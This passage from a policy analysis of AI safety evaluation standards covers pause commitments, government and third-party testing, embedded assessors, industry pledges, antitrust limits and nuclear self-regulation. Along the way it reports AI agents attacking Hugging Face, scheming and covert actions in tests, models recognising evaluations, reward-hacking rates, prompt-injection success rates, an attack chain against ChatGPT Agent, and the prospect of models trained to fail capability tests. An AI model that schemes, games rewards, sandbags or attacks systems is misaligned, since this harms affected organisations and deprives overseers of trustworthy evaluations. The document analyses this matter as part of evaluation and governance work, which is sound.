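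The clause covers safeguards, but applying it depends on tests, because OpenAI can't rigorously confirm that a rival's model has High capability unless it can compare the rival's results with its own. Without a shared evaluation standard, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that a rival had lapsed, or miss a real lapse.

Anthropic's commitment used to be much less conditional. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, would require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. But Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

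In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, in an update that Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the policy's most significant yet. According to Firstpost, the company told reporters that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. TheZvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* interprets the change to mean that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if somebody else has already released one.

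A rival that believed Anthropic's old commitment could be nearly certain that Anthropic would be strict. The rival's best response was to be strict too in a stag hunt with the first table's payoffs, but to be lax and take Anthropic's customers in a prisoner's dilemma. The new policy makes Anthropic harder to exploit but also harder to rely on. In the stag hunt, a rival will be lax if it is no longer at least 75% sure that Anthropic will be strict.

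The two companies' conditions also differ. OpenAI's depends on whether a rival has adequate safeguards, while Anthropic's, as Semafor describes it, depends on how close the competition is. A developer that is months ahead loses little by pausing for two weeks, but one in a close race could lose a lot, even to a responsible competitor.

Developers have still adopted strict measures without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new requirements slow its releases. It now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. But OpenAI adopted these measures after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California has since sued OpenAI over what the state calls a loss of control.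 OpenAI may therefore have more to lose from another incident than from delaying its releases.

### How tests become alike without an agreement

Government testers can run the same test on different companies' models. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range also used for GPT-5.5. America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated OpenAI's models for cyber, chemical and biological risks for more than a year, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). CAISI also found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use a computer for its user. Combined with a way of misleading the agent, they allowed an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI at first thought the product's security measures made the weaknesses useless to an attacker, but on further analysis it found a way past those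 measures.

OpenAI's agreements with both institutes are voluntary, however. A government institute can make evaluations more alike only among companies that either give it access to their models before release or publish the models for anyone to download.

The law is stricter in the European Union than in the US and Britain, where evaluations were voluntary as of April 2025, according to The Decoder. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Act doesn't name the tests or set a passing score. An optional code of practice gives more detail. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

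California requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of outsiders' role in them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both laws will make the developers' documents more alike, but each company can still choose its own tests and thresholds.

Tests also converge because some outside evaluators work for several developers. Apollo Research and OpenAI built tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports signs of scheming in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI then trained two of its models to reason about a rule against such behaviour. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in one and from 8.7% to 0.3%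 in the other, although some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

When developers use the same evaluator, its mistakes can also affect all of them. Pattern Labs, which OpenAI named in its survey answer, now operates as Irregular. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to tests that Irregular misconfigured.

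According to OpenAI, in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their own safety evaluations, including tests of jailbreaking, hallucination and scheming, on the other's publicly released models. If two developers both run their tests on both sets of models, they can start to tell whether different results come from the models or the tests. But these models had already been released, so the exercise was not a pre-deployment evaluation, and neither company had to adopt the other's tests or thresholds afterwards. In TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, Wojciech Zaremba of OpenAI connects the exercise to the wider question of how the industry can set a safety standard while competing for talent and users.

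Public trackers don't need the developers' cooperation at all. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* give these rates, the first from 25 scenarios:

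| Model | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Google did badly here, but its Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Because each developer looks good on some tests, they could all agree to run the same ones and still argue about which should count.

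Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but there is no obvious sign of favouritism, since an Nvidia model had the worst result on prompt injection. Its connection to OpenAI is more awkward, because Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model had the best result on reward hacking. This is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

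Kolter hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". For that to happen, customers would have to act on the scores, so that developers lost business for being lax.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it with "employee-like access". On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. TheZvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms:

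| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope; a second assessment is still under negotiation |
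| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published findings |

These assessors can examine things that no public tracker can, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. By comparison, the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's.

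Many researchers still think OpenAI has broken its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a recently fired OpenAI employee who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop.

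OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

The publication terms are better than some of the criticism suggests. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The restriction on interviews is more serious, because Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. TheZvi also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments, which is what a reader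 of OpenAI's framework would most want to know.

The lack of common terms may hinder a shared standard as much as the limits on access do. Assessors examine different subjects, for different lengths of time and with different permissions, so their findings are hard to compare across developers. The auditing organisation AVERI proposed common terms when it launched in January 2026 with a framework of four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI is led by Miles Brundage, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 paper on cooperation. If developers stated which level each assessment had reached, outsiders could at least tell a brief review from a deep audit.

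### The case against one fixed test

If every developer had to pass the same published test, they would all know what to train for. Leaked questions are part of the problem, because a model may recognise them from its training data. Kumari reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied questions for this reason. But even a developer that has never seen the questions can train its model for that kind of task and neglect everything else.

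Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model this as a game. An evaluator publishes a rule for testing, a developer chooses the model that will score best under it, and the public benefits according to how well the model does on all the tasks that matter. The evaluator knows only some of those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published selection of test tasks can then guarantee the best model for the public, because for any such test there is some set of tasks on which the developer's best choice falls short. A fixed test can still lead to a good model, since training for it may happen to improve performance on the other tasks.

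Their remedy is to draw the test at random after the developer has finished the model. The developer then does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up. The public's loss is at most

4 × B × d,

where B is the largest difference in score that two models can show on any task, and d measures how far the developer's guess about the test is from what matters to the public. It runs from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no overlap. If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss can never be more than 1, so the formula says something useful only when d is below 0.25. A developer that knows more than the evaluator may prepare for risks that the evaluator hasn't thought of, but only if it believes they could be on the test.

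Secrecy becomes less effective over time because every round of testing reveals some tasks. In the version with repeated tests, the limit on the loss is 4 × B × m / (m + N), where m is the number of tasks the developer has seen and N is the number that exist. With N = 1,000, this guarantee becomes useless after seven rounds of 50 tasks but lasts for 33 rounds of 10. However, cutting each test from 50 tasks to 10 makes scores noisier, with about five times the variance in the average. Truong and colleagues find that the evaluator can recover only by continually adding new kinds of task, not by drawing fresh questions from the same pool.

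They assume that the developer always wants a high score. This is reasonable for tests of safeguards, but in a test of dangerous capabilities the developer would usually prefer a low score. The developer might train the model to refuse or fail the tasks it expects in the test, while leaving the same ability intact on other tasks. Secret tasks would help prevent this too, though the evaluator would also need a version of the model that rarely refuses.

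Under a shared standard, developers could agree publicly on the risks, the amount of effort, the threshold and the consequences, while an outside body kept the tasks private and replaced them regularly. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of safeguards with more than 1,010 prompts, makes 500 of them public and uses private ones to guard against contamination. It also pairs every harmful request with a harmless one, so a model can't do well on both measures by refusing everything. MINT Lab reports that MLCommons, an industry group, keeps reserve prompts for its AILuminate benchmark so that it can rotate them. MINT Lab also describes an arrangement in which an evaluator tests Google's model without letting Google see the prompts.

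## Collective pledges and the plan for a standards body

Since 2023, AI developers have signed four joint pledges with governments, founded one industry body and begun planning another. Each pledge includes a promise about testing, but none has yet led to a test that every signatory must run.

### The first pledges

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models internally and externally before release, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Eight more companies joined in September, including Cohere and Nvidia. The commitments covered only models more powerful than the best available at the time, and the companies intended to follow them until laws on the same issues took effect.

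*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 signatories. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half, and the average for protecting model weights was 17%. The researchers could credit only what companies disclosed, so some low scores may reflect secrecy, especially about security.

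Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum five days after the White House event, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum works on terminology and methods, and in 2025 it arranged an agreement under which members tell each other about vulnerabilities and threats. According to Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it, but it has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. Members are not required to follow its advice on testing.

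The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including xAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed them at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, and the number of signatories later grew to 20. Each company promised to define a level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025.

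METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Some of the frameworks were late or only drafts, but they are the clearest result of any of the pledges, probably because publication had a deadline and anyone could check whether a document existed. The Seoul text let each company choose its own thresholds, which helps explain why the developers' frameworks now look similar but their tests differ. The text also set no penalties. In 2026, when Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause, the other signatories had no way to hold it to the pause commitment it had made in Seoul.

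### How the planned body lost its supervisor

In 2026 the discussion turned to a permanent organisation. The usual model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, and it regulates them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. Thomas (2026) proposed a version for AI in April. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation in June, and Google's plan used the FINRA structure.

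On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body led by the United States. Developers would reportedly share models with the body up to 30 days before release. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Tabassi and Duffy think such a body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem.

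Thirty days' notice is nearly twice as long as the gap between the releases of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A body with that much notice could have examined both models at once. If both companies had faced the same wait, neither would have fallen behind by accepting it. But the body would also have known both companies' release plans, which are among the most sensitive facts a competitor could learn.

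The industry would fund Hassabis's body, which would work under federal oversight. Amodei wanted a stronger one, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) therefore compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been involved in developing. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the effort stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the stall to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then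 told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before Amodei called for common safety standards in his essay of 12 September. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nine days later, the proposed body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), but no government supervisor.

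### What the planned body would do

李 lists four functions:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how developers should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI, the American government's testing institute, already does some of this work, but some members doubt that it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. They would like further tests in addition to CAISI's. How the two organisations would divide the work is also undecided.

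Certifying auditors without setting a test might change little for developers. Two certified auditors could use different tests and thresholds, and a developer could choose the more lenient auditor. SAFA would make evaluations more alike only if it also specified what auditors must test, or at least how to show that two tests are equally demanding.

Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would define which models need an evaluation. The planners do not expect to include Meta or the many developers of open models (models that anyone can download) in the first round, but could add them later if their models became capable enough.

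Three members would be a small base for a strict standard. If there are eight developers and only the three members are strict, then only two of each member's seven rivals, or 29%, are strict. That is below the adoption threshold in both earlier examples, which was 75% without a penalty on laxness and about 44% with a penalty of 5. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may care much more about each other than about the rest. If at least three quarters of the competitive pressure on each comes from the other two, a standard among the three could last even without a penalty.

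The reports don't describe any enforcement powers for SAFA. FINRA can fine brokers and bar them from the business, and a broker can't leave FINRA and keep trading with the public. A developer that failed SAFA's tests could presumably resign and release its model anyway, unless customers, insurers or the law made membership worth keeping.

The working group's list of people who might fill the organisation's senior posts included former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and former White House advisers from both parties. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers, although the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI, so he would know both organisations well but might find it awkward to rule against OpenAI.

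The planned launch is by early 2027, and by 4 December none of the three companies had announced that SAFA was operating.

### The White House Accord

While SAFA was still a plan, the government obtained its own pledge. On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

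Each signatory promised to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text does not specify a common auditor or a single method of testing.

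On 3 December, the administration and the companies set some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
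| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these commitments, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But the six companies could each set different "minimum internal standards" and meet every deadline without any two running the same test. The Seoul signatories similarly produced a dozen frameworks with different thresholds.

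The Accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's AI task force, said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The FTC can already sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might have a case against a developer that publicly promised an audit and never held one, but a developer that kept its promise with a weak audit would be much harder to sue. In mid-October, the White House set up the task force for only 120 days. Unless the administration extends it, it will expire about two weeks after the last deadline.

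Participation has varied from one arrangement to the next:

| Developer | White House, 2023 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | No | Yes | No |
| Zhipu AI | No | No | Yes | No |
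| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Four developers joined all of these arrangements, but only the Seoul pledge included a Chinese developer. That pledge also let each company set its own thresholds, which may be why so many signed.

### The Paris call

In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

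The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of problems, and shut down systems that go wrong. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, a commitment closer to a shared evaluation standard than anything in the Accord. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these promises.

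OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to work on common standards in Paris, in Washington and through their own planned body. If those efforts produce different tests, a developer could follow whichever is easiest and truthfully claim to meet an international standard. Google's absence matters for the same reason, since it is supposed to be one of SAFA's three founders.

### What the companies want

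The three companies planning SAFA agree more on the need for common rules than on who should enforce them. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, collects these statements and notes that the earlier round of calls had led to no new laws.

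Amodei has moved furthest towards legislation. In September, he called for coordination within the industry and said that some of it would need government support. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. Anthropic had already shared a draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) explains that outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and would have 72 hours to report certain serious kinds of imminent danger.

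Under the draft bill, the Commerce Department could stop a release only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model could fail a shared test without meeting that condition. Testing would be compulsory, but developers could still decide for themselves what to do about many bad results.

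Amodei also thinks companies can spread good practice without a pledge. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. If he is right, the job market can give companies more reason to be strict, but he has a stake in the result. This should also work better for practices that appeal to recruits than for expensive tests they never hear about.

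Zuckerberg and Huang opposed the supervised body but signed the Accord. Zuckerberg called the Accord a starting point for industry-wide standards. The two positions are compatible if their objection is to an outside authority over their companies.

### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez of Cohere made the most serious accusation, that the leading developers are forming a "cartel". A cartel normally raises prices or limits output, but companies can also protect themselves by writing rules that their smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

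David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's legislative plan "regulatory capture". He says that big developers can absorb the fixed costs while makers of many small, specialised models can't. For example, if meeting a standard cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion, but 10% for one with $200 million.

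An exemption for small companies would address much of this. The rules in Anthropic's framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its AI business brings in over $500 million a year or its AI research costs over $1 billion. But a small developer could also release a dangerous model, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A standard could instead depend on a model's capabilities, with cheap initial tests for everyone and expensive ones only for models that do well on them.

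Neither solution addresses Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would choose the tests that determine which of their competitors need an evaluation, and they know best which tests their own models can pass. Cohere did sign the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that Gomez doesn't object to every common standard, though governments also took part in that call.

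Other critics doubt that the industry would be strict enough with itself. Stan reports that Bill Gates considers self-regulation insufficient for AI. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and banking supervisors. He argues that banks take their supervisors seriously because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR has no such power over Anthropic. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new institution.

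Some politicians think even mandatory testing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

SAFA could be both too hard on small competitors and too easy on its founders. Both problems would be less likely if people from outside the founding companies chose the tests and SAFA published its reasons for each threshold.

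### What competition law allows

American competition law affects all of these plans because Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Developers that sign a pledge, or privately assure each other that they will wait, have probably made an agreement, but a developer that delays a model on its own initiative has not, even if a rival learns of the delay and does the same.

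Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, restrict output or divide up customers as illegal in themselves. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A shared test can pass this examination fairly easily because each developer can still release its model when it likes, set its own price and try to beat the others' scores. The test also makes models easier for customers to compare, which may increase competition. A shared release date is different because developers compete to release first. A court might regard an agreement to wait as a restriction on output. If it did, the developers could not defend the agreement by showing that it made people safer.

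The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Congress had chosen competition as the general rule, so the engineers would have to ask Congress for an exception.

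Agreements to delay a technology have also led to legal trouble. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers were allegedly delaying a safety improvement, while AI developers would be delaying a product until it was safer. That difference might persuade a prosecutor not to sue, but the engineers' case suggests that it would be a weak defence in court.

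Even a technical standard can break the law if it limits how good a product may be. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The agreement partly covered the size of the tanks for the cleaning fluid. The Commission did not object to a common design for the filler neck. Developers therefore face much less legal risk if they agree on a minimum amount of testing than if they agree on how much testing is enough.

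The way companies write a standard can also be illegal. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit (the pipes that hold electrical wiring) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of America's main electrical code. They packed a meeting of the private association that wrote the code and won by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued one of them, and the Supreme Court ruled against the steel company in 1988. If SAFA's founders chose a test because an open-model competitor would fail it, that competitor could bring a similar case.

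The following ratings are rough, because no American court has ruled on any such agreement among AI developers:

| What the developers agree on | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for reporting results | Makes models easier to compare | Low |
| A common minimum test | Leaves each developer free to release and to do more | Low, if the test is open and fair to rivals |
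| A score above which nobody releases | Keeps some products off the market | Uncertain |
| A date before which nobody releases | Delays products regardless of their risk | High |
| Refusing to deal with developers outside the standard | Excludes competitors | High |

The last row is a problem for exclusion, one of the most successful methods in the network experiments. An agreement among AI developers to exclude a lax competitor could be an illegal boycott. Each developer is usually free to refuse a partnership on its own, but the threat of refusal is weaker when others might accept.

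### Protection for standards work

Congress has given standards organisations some protection under competition law. Someone who wins a private competition case normally receives three times the damages suffered. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government of its work pays only the actual damages if it loses. Courts must also judge its standards work, including the use of a standard to test products, by the rule of reason.

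The protection applies only if the organisation is open, balances different interests, follows fair procedures, allows appeals and works by consensus. It also covers only the organisation, so OpenAI or Google would still face the ordinary rules for its own part in the work. A SAFA run by three developers might not qualify, which gives its founders a legal reason to let in competitors and outsiders.

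Government supervision could protect a self-regulator further, but only for decisions the government actually reviews. In 1963, the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members to cut their direct telephone lines to two Texas brokerage firms without giving the firms a hearing. The exchange regulated its members under federal securities law, but no agency had the power to review that order. If the developers set up SAFA without federal oversight, they would not have to wait for the government, but they would give up the best argument for this immunity.

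Developers also have little official guidance on cooperation between competitors, because the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. He now chairs the FTC and leads the AI task force's committee on law enforcement. He therefore helps oversee an Accord whose signatories have agreed to develop standards together, and also leads an agency that could sue them over how they do it.

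Anthropic has asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety coordination are legal. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination on pace are "legally challenging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is partly justified for evaluation, since developers can do a lot of joint work on tests without an exemption. But companies that want to slow down together do have a legal problem, whatever their motives.

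### Pausing together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 that combines shared evaluation with a shared slowdown. *Coordinated pausing* has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
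4. Researchers study the dangerous capability, and the developers put suitable safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step protects a developer that tests carefully and finds a problem from falling behind as a result. In the first payoff table, a developer that is strict while its rival is lax gets 0, and the rival gets 14. If the rival must pause too, most of that gap should disappear.

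The third step also makes pauses much more frequent. Suppose six developers each have an independent 10% chance of failing an evaluation in any three-month period. At least one of them will fail in about 47% of those periods, so each developer would have to pause nearly five times as often as its own results required. A developer that was far ahead would have good reason to leave, while one that was behind might welcome the pauses or even be tempted to report a doubtful failure to stop the leader. Limiting the pause to work closely related to the danger would help, if the developers could agree on what is related.

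The first two steps carry the least legal risk. A developer may test its own model and stop its own work, and several developers may use a common test. The fourth step could qualify as joint research, which has legal protection similar to that for standards work, and the protection would then cover the participating companies. The third and fifth steps carry the most risk because the developers stop together and restart by a common rule.

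Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and the law would treat them differently.

| Version | How it works | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers pause under public pressure, without a formal agreement | Private assurances between them could count as an agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers agree in advance to pause together | A court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output |
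| Shared auditor | Each developer contracts with the same auditor and pauses if any developer's model fails | Competitors can't avoid the law just by agreeing through a third party |
| Legal requirement | The government requires evaluations and pauses | Little, since the developers would be obeying a law |

The shared auditor looks attractive because developers wouldn't have to exchange confidential results directly. The auditor could tell the other developers only that a model had failed and which work to stop. But if each developer signs because it knows the others are signing, a court could find that they had all made a single agreement with each other. The conditional pledges that solve the coordination problem in theory have this feature, since each pledge binds only if enough other developers make it.

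Alaga and Schuett consider coordinated pausing promising but name competition law as one of the obstacles. The legal requirement removes most of that obstacle and also binds developers that would never sign a pledge. Amodei's November proposal includes such a pause. Every developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, even if the new model passed its tests. This would be easier to check than a pause that depends on which work is related to a failure, but it would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones.

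## Self-regulation in other industries

Self-regulation among competitors has precedents outside AI. Nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers, stockbrokers and gene-synthesis companies have all adopted common rules, and some of these industries have decades of results.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards across the industry. INPO now has 22 members.

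The nuclear plant operators had good reason to worry about each other, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against every plant in the country. One executive told Claims Journal (2010), "We sink or swim together." The blogger Devanney points out that the operators also in effect insured one another against serious accidents under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability.

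Sharing losses doesn't by itself make a developer strict. If a developer in the first payoff table lost an extra 5 whenever its rival was lax, its own choice wouldn't change that loss, so its adoption threshold would still be 0.75. But it would then have a reason to pay for inspections of its rival.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes its standards with the industry, and they often go beyond what the law requires. It describes its methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO makes a major visit to each plant about every two years. A full review involves 18 to 25 specialists who, among other things, watch the plant's crews respond to simulated emergencies. INPO gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents its findings to the operator's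 chief executive. Many of the inspectors come from other operators. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. People on these assignments learn how other plants handle the same problems and take that knowledge back to their own.

The reports are confidential, and INPO expects members not to use them for competitive advantage. But the operators' mutual insurer receives copies, and the results affect insurance rates. If an operator doesn't respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive talks to the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

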